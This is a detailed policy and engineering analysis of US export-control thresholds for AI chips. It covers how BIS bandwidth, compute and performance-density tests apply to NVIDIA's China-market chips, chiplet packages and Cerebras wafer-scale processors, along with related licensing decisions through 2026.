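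The transfer rate remained in 3A991.p, a separate entry for less powerful chips. A circuit falls under that entry if it reaches 8 trillion operations per second or if its transfer rate is at least 150 GB/s, again not counting volatile memory. The person who wrote the reply may have had this entry in mind, but that isn't what they wrote. The entry's controls are much weaker than those of 3A090. BIS lists it for anti-terrorism reasons. When the entry was written in 2022, that meant a licence requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not for China.

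BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. Removing the bandwidth condition brought the A800 and H800 under 3A090 because their computing power alone was now enough to qualify. DIGITIMES named the A800 among the affected products. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density test was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds" in which a buyer connects many chips.

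Without a bandwidth test, NVIDIA could cut processing performance and keep bandwidth, the reverse of what it had done with the H800. Its next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of only 2,368 but the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as an H100. It also has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100. Memory bandwidth is particularly valuable for running a finished model, because a chip producing text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory.

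### The April 2025 licence letters

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

The government did this without a new public rule. NVIDIA said the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That matches a power in the October 2022 rule, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security notify an individual company that certain exports need a licence because of such a risk.

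The disclosures gave no numbers. The *Financial Times* reported them from a message that Intel sent to Chinese customers. A chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three thresholds:

| Measure | Reported threshold (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total DRAM bandwidth | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,028 |
| Both added together | 1,700 | 5,028 |

The H20's input-output figure in the table is the sum of its NVLink and PCIe bandwidth. This is slightly below the threshold, so the H20 needed a licence because of its memory. Reaching any one of these thresholds was enough to require a licence, regardless of the chip's computing power. A designer could no longer keep fast links by reducing computing power, or keep computing power by slowing the links.

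The combined threshold stops designers from approaching both separate limits at once. A chip with 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth could have less than 400 GB/s for everything else. Because the threshold applies to the sum, it also matters less how a regulator classifies a link. If a designer moves some memory to another package and connects it over a network link of the same speed, that bandwidth counts as input-output instead of memory bandwidth, but the total stays the same.

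NVIDIA again designed a chip to fit the bandwidth limit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the RTX6000D, a new chip for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

BIS did not publish the letters, so no public text shows whether traffic between dies in the same package counts as input-output bandwidth. This does not affect the H20, which has one processing die. In a two-die chip with a link like Blackwell's, each die would be far above the threshold of 1,100 GB/s if that traffic counts, and possibly below it if it does not.

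### The January 2026 definitions

In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts a circuit's inputs and outputs toward interconnect bandwidth, including a "system peripheral bus" such as PCIe. It excludes only links to other circuits in the same package.

This exclusion changes the result for the two dies with 400 GB/s each to the outside and 10,000 GB/s between them:

| Definition | Each die as a device (GB/s) | Package as one device (GB/s) |
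|---|---:|---:|
| October 2022, all circuits except volatile memory | 10,400 | 800 |
| January 2026, all circuits outside the package | 400 | 800 |

Under the 2022 wording, a seller would want BIS to count the package, because that made the bandwidth 13 times lower. Under the 2026 wording, the seller would want BIS to count the die, but that only halves the bandwidth. The choice matters less under the new definition, at least when the outside links are on the processing dies themselves.

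In AMD's MI325X, the eight processing dies sit on top of separate dies that carry the links to memory and to other packages. If each processing die counts as a device, all its links go to other circuits in the same package, and its interconnect bandwidth is zero.

BIS guarded against the same problem for memory with its note that DRAM traffic counts however the circuit reaches the memory. It has no matching note for interconnect bandwidth that passes through another die. This is another reason to count all the logic dies in a package as one integrated circuit, because the dies with the outside links are then part of the circuit and their bandwidth counts.

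The notes sort memory traffic by the path it takes:

| Location of the memory | Total DRAM bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Same package, such as HBM | Counts | Does not count |
| Outside the package but attached directly, such as graphics memory (GDDR) | Counts | Counts on a literal reading |
| Another package, reached over a link such as NVLink | Does not count | Counts |

The middle row reflects a drafting flaw. BIS names GDDR as an example of memory whose traffic counts toward total DRAM bandwidth. But GDDR is outside the package, and the 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth lacks the 2022 exception for volatile memory, so the same traffic could also count as interconnect bandwidth.

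An exporter might even argue that the traffic counts only as interconnect bandwidth, because BIS exempts memory that a circuit reaches "remotely over an interconnect medium". That argument would be weak for memory chips wired directly to the processor, and it would leave BIS's GDDR example with little purpose.

Exporters have a reason to classify bandwidth as interconnect rather than DRAM bandwidth, because the rule limits total DRAM bandwidth to 6,500 GB/s but sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth.

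A processor might have 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and another 1,000 GB/s to extra memory. If the extra memory is in the same package, total DRAM bandwidth is 7,000 GB/s, which is over the ceiling. If the extra memory is in another package and the processor reaches it over a network link, total DRAM bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s, which is under the ceiling. The processor can read data at the same rate in both cases, though with more delay in the second.

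So the notes ensure that remote memory appears in one measure or the other, but not that a limit applies to it. BIS decides each application separately, so it can still refuse a licence for a product with unusually high interconnect bandwidth.

The 2026 ceiling of 6,500 GB/s is also much higher than the reported 1,400 GB/s threshold in the 2025 letters. But the letters determined which chips needed a licence, while the ceiling determines only which applications BIS reviews case by case.

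### Should links inside the package count?

The main argument for excluding links inside the package from a bandwidth limit is that they do not help a buyer build a larger cluster. The manufacturer decides which dies share a package, and the buyer cannot add more. To connect thousands of processors, the buyer has to use the links that leave the package, so a limit on clusters should apply to those links.

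The exclusion also treats single-die and chiplet designs alike. Nobody counts the wires inside a single die, although they carry far more data than any link between dies, so counting the links between dies would penalise chiplets for a manufacturing choice. Suppose a designer splits a large die with 800 GB/s of outside links into two smaller ones to improve yield. If each die were a device and internal links counted, the bandwidth would rise from 800 GB/s to 10,400 GB/s for each half, even though the processor could do nothing new and might be slightly slower.

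A practical argument is that a laboratory can reach the connectors or contacts where outside links end. Links between dies are sealed inside the package, and makers do not always publish the speed of those links.

The argument against the exclusion is that it favours large packages. Ten dies in a row, with 10,000 GB/s between neighbours, have nine internal links totalling 90,000 GB/s. If the package has 800 GB/s to the outside, it has the same interconnect bandwidth as the two-die package. Yet developers could run tensor parallelism across ten dies instead of two without using any of the bandwidth that counts toward the limit. The limit would also weaken as packaging improves.

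The rule also does not define "package." This matters little while packages are components of a familiar size, but manufacturers decide what to seal together, and the exclusion gives them a reason to seal more into each one.

Excluding links inside the package from a bandwidth limit is reasonable if a separate limit covers the computing power of the whole package, but a serious weakness otherwise. In the January 2026 rule, one die like the H200's has a TPP of 15,832, so adding a second would take the package well over the ceiling of 21,000 if BIS counts them together. The designer then gains little from putting a fast link inside the package, because the ceiling limits how much computing power the link can connect. If BIS counted each die separately, or if a rule capped only bandwidth, the designer could keep adding dies.

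## Compute limits, smaller chips and performance density

A limit on computing power per device gives designers a reason to split devices, whereas a limit on bandwidth per device gives them a reason to merge devices. Suppose a rule covers any device with a TPP (speed multiplied by bit length) of 4,800 or more. The rule covers a processor with a TPP of 9,000 if the designer sells it as one device, but not if the designer sells it as two devices of 4,500 each. A customer who buys both devices still gets the same total computing power.

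If a designer splits a processor in two to stay under the cap, the customer has to pay for a second package, and the two halves communicate over a slower link. If the added expense and delay are small, the cap achieves little. BIS tried to close this gap in October 2023 with a second measure, performance density, which stays the same when a processor is split into equal parts.

### The reason for a ratio

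Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic dies with non-planar transistors. BIS explained that without this measure, customers could get around the TPP limit by buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one.

Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) describes the target a little differently, as chip companies that combine several small chips. If a company joins small dies in one package and BIS counts the whole package, the dies' TPPs add up and the ordinary cap applies. But a buyer who connects separate packages does not create a new integrated circuit, so BIS needed the ratio because a TPP cap per circuit cannot cover the combined system.

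The law firm Shearman & Sterling's note *US Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* explains performance density in terms of the wafer. A wafer has a fixed area, so the performance density of its chips determines their combined computing power. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Leaving aside losses at the edge and from defects, a wafer of chips with a performance density of 5.92 has a total TPP of about 418,000, whether the factory cuts it into 80 large dies or 800 small ones.

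The ratio applies only to part of the range. These are the thresholds BIS set in 2023, rearranged by TPP. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| TPP | Under 3A090.a if density is | Under 3A090.b if density is | Under neither if density is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | – | – | Any |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Below 3.2 |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | Below 1.6 |
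| 4,800 or more | Any | – | – |

The 2023 rule required a licence to export data-centre chips covered by 3A090.a to China. Exporters could send chips covered by 3A090.b there under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing if they first notified BIS, which then had 25 days to require a licence application instead.

Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS added this exemption because it expected the new thresholds to cover a growing number of ordinary chips over time. Transistors shrink with each generation, so performance density rises even in products that have little to do with training AI.

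### Joining and splitting dies

For any two dies A and B, the density of a package containing both is:

density = (TPP of A + TPP of B) / (area of A + area of B)

If the two dies are identical, performance and area both double, so the performance density does not change. If they differ, the combined density is the average of the two dies' densities weighted by area, so it lies between them.

A designer therefore cannot escape a density threshold just by splitting a processor that exceeds it, because at least one piece will exceed it too. If every piece were below the threshold, their average would also be below it, and that average is the density of the original processor.

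But the ratio has no effect below a TPP of 1,600, and splitting can still get a chip under that floor. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would need four equal pieces to get below 4,800 and ten to get below 1,600:

15,832 / 4 = 3,958

15,832 / 10 = 1,583

The density test therefore raises the number of pieces from four to ten. Ten small packages are a much worse substitute for an H200 than four, because more of the traffic has to leave a package. But the buyer could still connect them, and 3A090 would not stop the sale.

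Designers can also lower performance density by adding silicon. A 400 mm² die with a TPP of 4,700 has a density of 11.75, so it falls under 3A090.a. Adding a second 400 mm² die that does no AI calculation lowers the package's density to 5.875, which moves it to 3A090.b without making the processor any weaker. How much this would cost the designer depends on which silicon counts toward the area.

### Which silicon counts

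BIS answered several questions about area in December 2023.

| Part of the package | Does its area count? |
|---|---|
| Memory built into a logic die (SRAM) | Yes, as part of the whole die |
| Logic chiplets with non-planar transistors | Yes, all of them |
| Chiplets with planar transistors | No |
| Logic dies stacked on other logic dies | Yes, every layer |
| HBM stacks | No |

Performance density falls as the counted area grows, so sellers benefit when more area counts. Excluding planar chiplets removes the cheapest way to add area, since planar transistors belong to older manufacturing processes. A designer who wants to lower the density has to pay for more modern silicon.

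Leaving out HBM matters even more because each stack contains many dies. If each of the 96 memory dies in a Blackwell Ultra package had an area of 100 mm², they would add 9,600 mm² to about 1,600 mm² of logic. At a TPP of 60,000, the performance density would be about 5.4 with the memory counted and 37.5 without it.

Counting the area of SRAM on a logic die helps the seller, because a chip with a lot of built-in memory has a lower performance density than one that uses the same area for calculation. Excluding the SRAM would be hard to administer, because separating memory from logic requires the designer's plans or a detailed teardown, while anyone with the bare die can measure its outline.

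It is unclear whether a die that contains only SRAM, stacked on a processor as extra cache, should count. It functions as memory, but a factory may make it with the same process as logic. BIS left out HBM because it "is memory, not logic", which suggests that such a die should not count either. Its answer about SRAM covers only memory on a logic die. For stacked designs in general, BIS asked companies to send specific examples.

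An exporter may not know a chip's die area. TPP can usually be calculated from a datasheet, but makers do not always publish die sizes, and a distributor has no reason to measure them. For notifications under the exception, the exporter can authorise BIS to get the figure from the chip's designer. BIS expected to have the figure already in most cases.

### The ratio on real chips

The H200 is a simple case because it has one logic die. The area of a Hopper die is 814 mm², so:

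15,832 / 814 = 19.4

AMD's MI325X requires more care. Its eight processing dies sit on top of other logic dies, and every layer counts. Commonly reported estimates put each processing die at about 115 mm² and each of the four dies below at about 370 mm², which gives 920 mm² for the upper layer and 1,480 mm² for the lower:

Upper layer only: 20,919 / 920 = 22.7

Both layers: 20,919 / 2,400 = 8.7

Counting every layer cuts the MI325X's performance density by more than half, but the chip still needs a licence because its TPP is far above 4,800.

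| Product | Counted logic area (mm²) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NVIDIA A100 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 814 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,400 | 20,919 | about 8.7 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The density threshold of 5.92 is 2% below the A100's density, and the TPP threshold of 4,800 is 4% below the A100's TPP. Both thresholds seem to have been chosen so that the A100 would slightly exceed them.

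The density test also settles part of the dispute over whether an integrated circuit is a die or a package. If each processing die in the MI325X were a separate circuit, its TPP would be only 2,615, well below 4,800. But each die would still fall under 3A090.a, because its density would be under 5.92 only if its area were more than 442 mm², nearly four times the estimate. The choice between die and package does matter for the January 2026 ceilings, which have no density test.

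### How much silicon a weaker chip needs

The thresholds can be turned into minimum areas. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs this much logic to get below each density:

Below 5.92: 4,800 / 5.92 = 811 mm²

Below 1.6: 4,800 / 1.6 = 3,000 mm²

The first area just fits on one die, since ASML's standard machines can print dies of up to 858 mm². A designer could therefore move such a chip from 3A090.a to 3A090.b by using one very large, rather inefficient die. The second area is 3.5 times that of the largest die, so it requires a package with at least four dies, unless the maker leaves the wafer uncut.

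Even at a TPP of 2,400, a density below 1.6 requires 1,500 mm², which is also too large for one die. So a data-centre chip with a single ordinary die can stay outside both paragraphs only if its TPP is below 2,400. Just under that level, the chip needs a density below 3.2, which takes about 750 mm² of logic.

NVIDIA's H20 fits this description almost exactly. Its TPP of 2,368 is within 2% of the maximum, and a full-size Hopper die with most of its computing power disabled provides the necessary area. The H20 uses as much logic silicon as an H200 but has 15% of the TPP, so a factory that makes H20s instead of H200s gets less than a sixth of the computing power from each wafer, as Shearman & Sterling's wafer argument implies.

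A package with several dies could have a higher TPP. Four dies of 750 mm², each with a TPP just under 1,200, would together have a TPP just under 4,800 and a density just under 1.6, so the package would fall under neither paragraph. It would have twice the H20's TPP but need nearly four times as much logic silicon. The links between the dies would not count toward any threshold in 3A090. This is the only case where the rule gives a seller a reason to want BIS to count a larger device. The buyer gets fast internal links, and the seller loses no advantage it would have had by selling four separate packages.

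The fixed thresholds also get stricter as chips improve. At Blackwell Ultra's density of about 37.5, a die reaches a TPP of 1,600 with 43 mm² of silicon. Any larger data-centre chip with the same density would fall under 3A090.a. NVIDIA would have to split one Blackwell Ultra processor across 38 packages to keep each below a TPP of 1,600.

### Half a Blackwell

NVIDIA's proposed B30A was a much less drastic split. Press reports in August 2025 described it as a chip for China based on the B300 (Blackwell Ultra). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*, it would have half the memory and one processing die instead of two.

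The most detailed public analysis came from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) estimated the B30A's TPP at 30,000 and argued against allowing its sale. The table uses their figures and the reported specifications, on the assumption that the B30A would keep the B300's full NVLink rate.

| | One B300 | One B30A | Two B30As |
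|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Processing dies | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| TPP | 60,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Logic area (mm², approximate) | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Performance density (approximate) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| HBM (GB) | 288 | 144 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Link between the two dies (GB/s) | 10,000 | – | 1,800 |

Two B30As match one B300 in every row except the last. For example, a model that occupies 3,600 GB fits in 13 B300s (26 dies) or 25 B30As (25 dies).

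NVIDIA was expected to charge about half as much for the B30A, so the buyer's extra costs would come mainly from the equipment around the chips. Adamson and colleagues estimated these costs for two clusters of eight-GPU servers with the same total peak speed and memory bandwidth.

A B300 costs about $53,000 and a B30A would reportedly have cost about $22,500, so two B30As would have been cheaper than one B300. But twice as many chips need twice as many servers, which also doubles the number of other server parts. Based on the prices of H200 and H20 servers, the analysis estimates that a server would cost $530,000 with B300s and $293,000 with B30As. Two B30A servers would cost $586,000, or 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.

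It assumes that network costs rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, so they double. For energy, it uses the H20 again. An H20 server draws 4.2 kilowatts and an H200 server draws 10.2, so two H20 servers use about 0.8 times as much power as one H200 server.

| Cost | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | Multiplier for B30As | Cost in a B30A cluster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 78% |
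| Network between servers | 19% | 2.0 | 38% |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 124% |

On this estimate, halving the package raises the cost of an equivalent cluster by about a quarter. Adamson and colleagues point out that a government that wanted the cluster could easily cover the difference with subsidies.

### Would the smaller packages work as well?

The total is sensitive to the assumptions about energy and the network. The H20 is a poor guide to the B30A's energy use because the H20 is a full-size die with reduced computing power, whereas the B30A would be half of a B300 running at full speed. If two B30A servers used as much energy as one B300 server, the total would rise to 126%. The doubled network cost may be too pessimistic, because a chip with half the computing power may need only half the network capacity, and two B30As could share one connection. If the network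 cost stayed the same, the total would be 105%.

A more serious objection is that the smaller packages would communicate more slowly. In a pair of B30As, traffic between the two dies would have to go over NVLink, at less than a fifth of the rate between the dies inside a B300. If each B30A had only half of the B300's NVLink bandwidth, the rate would be about an eleventh of the B300's.

Adamson and colleagues see little reason to expect that a B30A cluster would use its peak speed much less efficiently. They note that both chips have the same ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth, and that American laboratories already train on chips with quite different designs. The ratio is relevant to how long a die waits for its own memory, but not to how long it waits for another die. The laboratories' experience is better evidence, because developers do adapt their methods to the links they have.

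Most of a large cluster's traffic already crosses package boundaries. In a group of eight B300s that share the work on each layer, every die has one partner inside its package and 14 dies outside it. Splitting the packages slows the exchange with that partner. The slowdown would matter most for work that fits on two dies and would otherwise never use NVLink.

Suppose the slower links reduce the cluster's effective speed by 10%. Making up the loss would take about 11% more equipment, raising the total from 124% to 138%. A 20% loss would raise it to 155%. The extra equipment adds real cost, but it does not put any particular training run out of reach, because a buyer with enough money and electricity could build the same effective computing power from either chip.

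The supply of chips would then be the main constraint. Adamson and colleagues modelled the total computing power available to each country in 2026 in B300 equivalents, counting two B30As as one unit. With no exports and no smuggling, they estimated that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. If China bought 26% of the chips NVIDIA had planned to make, and NVIDIA could expand production to compensate, the United States would get 4 times as much. In their most extreme case, with 45% of the American industry's output going to China and no expansion, China would get 1.1 times as much as the United States.

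These October 2025 forecasts depended on guesses about Chinese purchases and factory capacity. But the calculation does not use package size. The results change with the quantity sold, which a limit on each chip does not control.

### What became of the B30A

In August 2025, President Trump said he might accept a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. In November, the White House told other agencies that it would not permit sales of NVIDIA's B30A, according to a report in The Information carried by Business Recorder (2025). NVIDIA had already given samples to Chinese customers and was changing the design, hoping the White House would reverse its decision.

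A month later Trump allowed sales of the older H200 instead, in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The B300 exceeds both the TPP and bandwidth ceilings of the January 2026 policy that followed. The B30A would be under the bandwidth ceiling but 43% over the TPP ceiling of 21,000, so NVIDIA would have had to cut the chip's computing power by another 30% to qualify.

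BIS did not include performance density in these ceilings, so splitting a processor could again bring it under the limit. A single-die version of the older B200 would fall below both ceilings, but two of them would equal a B200, which exceeds both.

The policy's other conditions block that product because it was not on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Even without that condition, NVIDIA could export very little of it, since the policy limits exports based on American sales and a chip designed only for China would have few American customers. This limit on quantity restricts such chips, as the density test does in 3A090.

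By November 2026 the administration had still not allowed Blackwell sales to China. On 18 November Trump said sales might be possible in two or three years, once NVIDIA had something better, and on 29 November he repeated that China should not have the chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Blackwell for China* (2026) found no written rule behind the remarks. According to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026), Congress was considering a bill that would ban exports of all NVIDIA chips to China for 18 months. Such a ban would make the number of dies in each package irrelevant.

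Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had by then stopped shipping even the Hopper products it was licensed to sell to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in its third quarter.

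## Processors made from a whole wafer

Splitting a processor helps a designer stay under a limit on computing power. Cerebras instead keeps nearly a whole wafer intact, so traffic that would cross dozens of package boundaries in a GPU cluster stays on one piece of silicon. In Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a filing for its public share offering, the founders say they chose this design because communication is "thousands of times faster on-chip, than across chips".

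### How Cerebras builds the processor

The lithography machine prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, and each copy fits within the reticle limit. A factory normally leaves narrow strips, called scribe lines, between the copies and saws along them. For Cerebras, TSMC runs wires across those strips to join each copy to its neighbours, then trims only the edge of the wafer. This leaves a square about 215 mm on each side, with an area of 46,225 mm², about the same as 57 Hopper dies.

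A piece of silicon that large almost always has defects. At 0.1 per square centimetre it would have about 46, and the yield formula with an exponent of 1 gives a 2% chance of a perfect wafer. Cerebras therefore divides the wafer into cores of about 0.05 mm² each, includes spares, and routes data around any that fail. The wafer has roughly 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. A defect in a GPU disables a much larger block. At the same defect rate, *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) puts the silicon lost to defects at no more than 2.2 mm² for the WSE-3, Cerebras' third-generation wafer, and 361 mm² for NVIDIA's H100.

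Each core has 48 KB of memory beside it and exchanges messages only with its four neighbours, according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026). The memory is SRAM, which other processors use for caches, and it totals 44 GB across all the cores. Every core can read its own memory at the same time, so the total memory bandwidth is very high.

Each CS-3 system contains one WSE-3 wafer. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three faster wafers called WSE-3 Turbo. The Turbo figures below come from StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*.

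| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Area (mm²) | 46,225 | 46,225 |
| Cores | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Memory on the wafer (GB) | 44 | 44 |
| Bandwidth of that memory (GB/s) | 21,000,000 | 43,200,000 |
| On-wafer network (GB/s) | 26,750,000 | 53,500,000 |
| Input-output, as published (GB/s) | 150 | 300 |
| Advertised 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 125,000 | 250,000 |

Published bandwidth figures for the WSE-3's on-wafer network differ by a factor of eight. Cerebras gives 214 petabits per second, or 26.75 petabytes per second, while *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* gives 215 petabytes per second. The paper's figure should probably be in petabits, since the Turbo's 53.5 petabytes per second is exactly double Cerebras' figure for the WSE-3.

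### Speed without sparsity

The advertised speeds cannot be used directly in the TPP formula, because BIS counts only dense calculations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the WSE-3's figure is for sparse 16-bit calculations and that Cerebras has not disclosed a dense equivalent. StorageReview also labels the Turbo's speed as sparse, although Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* gives the same number without mentioning sparsity.

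There are two ways to estimate the dense speed. When it launched the WSE-3, Cerebras claimed that sparsity speeds up training by as much as eight times. If the advertised figure includes that full gain:

125,000 / 8 = 15,625 trillion operations per second

The other estimate starts from the previous wafer, the WSE-2. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives it 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second from 850,000 cores. A WSE-3 core can do twice as many calculations per clock cycle. At the same clock speed:

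7,500 × 2 × 900,000 / 850,000 = 15,882 trillion operations per second

The estimates agree to within 2%. Multiplying them by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 250,000 for the WSE-3, and the Turbo's should be about 500,000. The legal result doesn't depend on a precise figure, because the WSE-3's TPP would fall below the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 only if its dense speed were less than about 1/95 of its advertised speed.

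Cerebras advertises the Turbo as having 56 times the compute of an NVIDIA B300. Its estimated TPP is about 8 times the B300's (500,000 versus 60,000), because BIS ignores sparse speeds and the B300 gets its highest TPP from 4-bit numbers.

### The wafer under each US measure

| Measure | Limit | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | Which reach it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Transfer rate, October 2022 (GB/s) | 600 | 300 | 600 | Turbo only |
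| TPP, 3A090.a | 4,800 | about 250,000 | about 500,000 | Both |
| TPP, January 2026 ceiling | 21,000 | about 250,000 | about 500,000 | Both |
| Performance density, 3A090.a | 5.92 | about 5.4 | about 10.8 | Turbo only |
| Total DRAM bandwidth, January 2026 ceiling (GB/s) | 6,500 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Transistors, foundry presumption (billions) | 30 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Both |

The transfer rates in the table add both directions. A CS-3 has twelve 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet ports, for the total of 1.2 terabits per second that Cerebras publishes. Ethernet runs at its rated speed in each direction, so the two-way total is 2.4 terabits per second, or 300 GB/s. That is half the October 2022 threshold, so the 2022 test would not have covered the WSE-3 however much computing power it had. The processor's internal network is roughly 90,000 times as fast as these external connections, which makes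 a wafer-scale processor an extreme case of the gap in a bandwidth-only limit.

The Turbo has double the input-output bandwidth. If its published figure also covers only one direction, the total for both directions is 600 GB/s, which just meets the 2022 test. But BIS had dropped that test almost three years before Cerebras introduced the Turbo.

The result is clearest for TPP, and the dispute over dies and packages does not arise. An uncut wafer is a single piece of semiconductor whose circuits are inseparable, so it fits the definition of a monolithic integrated circuit. A seller cannot divide the wafer's TPP by 84 even though the factory printed 84 copies of a pattern on it.

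Performance density is a poor test for wafer-scale processors because memory built into a logic die counts toward the area, and the WSE-3 has a great deal of it. Its performance density is 250,000 / 46,225, or 5.4, which is less than a third of the H200's and slightly below the 5.92 threshold. TechInsights noted that the WSE-2 also had less speed per unit of area than leading GPUs. The WSE-3 still falls under 3A090.a because of its TPP.

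The ceiling on total DRAM bandwidth does not restrict the wafer, because the wafer's memory is SRAM. Cerebras uses DRAM to hold large models, but in separate machines that the wafer reaches over a network, so the traffic counts as interconnect bandwidth. Even if BIS counted that traffic as DRAM bandwidth, it could not exceed the 300 or 600 GB/s that enters and leaves the wafer. Both wafers would also have stayed below all three bandwidth thresholds reported from the April 2025 licence letters.

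Leaving SRAM bandwidth out of the total is a serious gap, because memory bandwidth matters most for running finished models. The WSE-3 can read its entire 44 GB of on-chip memory in about 2 microseconds, while an H200 needs about 9 milliseconds to read the same amount from HBM. Customers pay for that speed. Cerebras values its agreement to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity at more than $20 billion. BIS could not close the gap just by adding SRAM bandwidth to the total, because ordinary processors also read their caches at thousands of GB/s. It would need a second condition, such as a minimum amount of on-chip memory.

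The slow outside links matter less for some work, such as running a large model split across wafers by pipeline parallelism. Holding a 3,600 GB model in SRAM takes 82 wafers, but each wafer passes on only a short list of numbers for each token. If the list has 16,000 numbers at 16 bits each, it is 32 kilobytes and takes about 0.1 microseconds to leave a Turbo at 300 GB/s. The delay between wafers, which Cerebras puts at 2 microseconds or more, is many times longer. Serving many users multiplies the traffic, but only a very low bandwidth cap would make this use impractical.

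A developer can instead train a model on one WSE-3 by keeping the parameters off the wafer and sending them in layer by layer. One pass over the same 3,600 GB would then take 24 seconds at 150 GB/s. The developer can spread that time over a large batch of training examples, but a tighter bandwidth cap would still slow this method.

### Export licences for the Gulf

Cerebras' most important foreign customer has been G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 accounted for 83% of Cerebras' revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024). By September 2024, BIS had licensed Cerebras to send its CS-2 systems, which contain the WSE-2, to G42.

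Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, traces the licence requirement to the October 2023 rule, which the company says covers "certain components of our products". The filing doesn't specify which control entry applies. Based on the TPP estimate, the wafer belongs under 3A090.a and the complete system under 4A090. The timing also fits, but it is weak evidence about the bandwidth test because the October 2022 controls on advanced chips applied to China, and BIS extended the licence requirement to the UAE only in 2023.

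By the time of that report, Cerebras had licences to export the CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 to G42 and to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. BIS attached strict security and compliance conditions to the licences to prevent diversion or misuse of the machines. Cerebras warns that if it or a customer breaks these conditions, BIS could revoke a licence even after the company has built the systems.

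BIS then removed the licence requirement for advanced computing items sent to the UAE government and approved companies, effective 10 July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42 and its affiliate Core42 among the companies. The two UAE-based AI companies on the list must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for the same hardware.

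The wafer's TPP made it subject to export controls, but whether it could be exported depended on the buyer. The United States has also set export quantities for the Gulf in terms of NVIDIA's products. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300 chips each. If officials converted by TPP, one WSE-3 would count as about four of those chips, or about two if "GB300" means the module with two GPUs.

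### Wafers put back together

A manufacturer can also cut the wafer up, test the dies, and reassemble the good ones into a unit about as large as a wafer. TSMC, which calls its version system-on-wafer, places the dies side by side on a temporary carrier and builds layers of fine wiring across all of them. With this method, the design does not have to tolerate dozens of defects, and the manufacturer can combine dies from different wafers and processes.

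Tesla used the method for Dojo, a computer it designed to train its driving software. Each Dojo "training tile" is a five-by-five grid of identical 645 mm² dies. Tesla rates each die at 362 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives each die a TPP of 5,792. Tesla broke up the Dojo team in August 2025, but the tile remains a useful comparison because it resembles the WSE-3. It also keeps its working memory in SRAM beside small cores, and its nearest DRAM is on separate cards.

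| | WSE-3 | Dojo tile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pieces of logic silicon | 1 | 25 |
| Logic area (mm²) | 46,225 | 16,125 |
| Memory on the logic silicon (GB) | 44 | 11 |
| TPP of the whole unit | about 250,000 | 144,800 |
| TPP of one piece | about 250,000 | 5,792 |
| Performance density | about 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Outside bandwidth, both directions (GB/s) | 300 | 36,000 |

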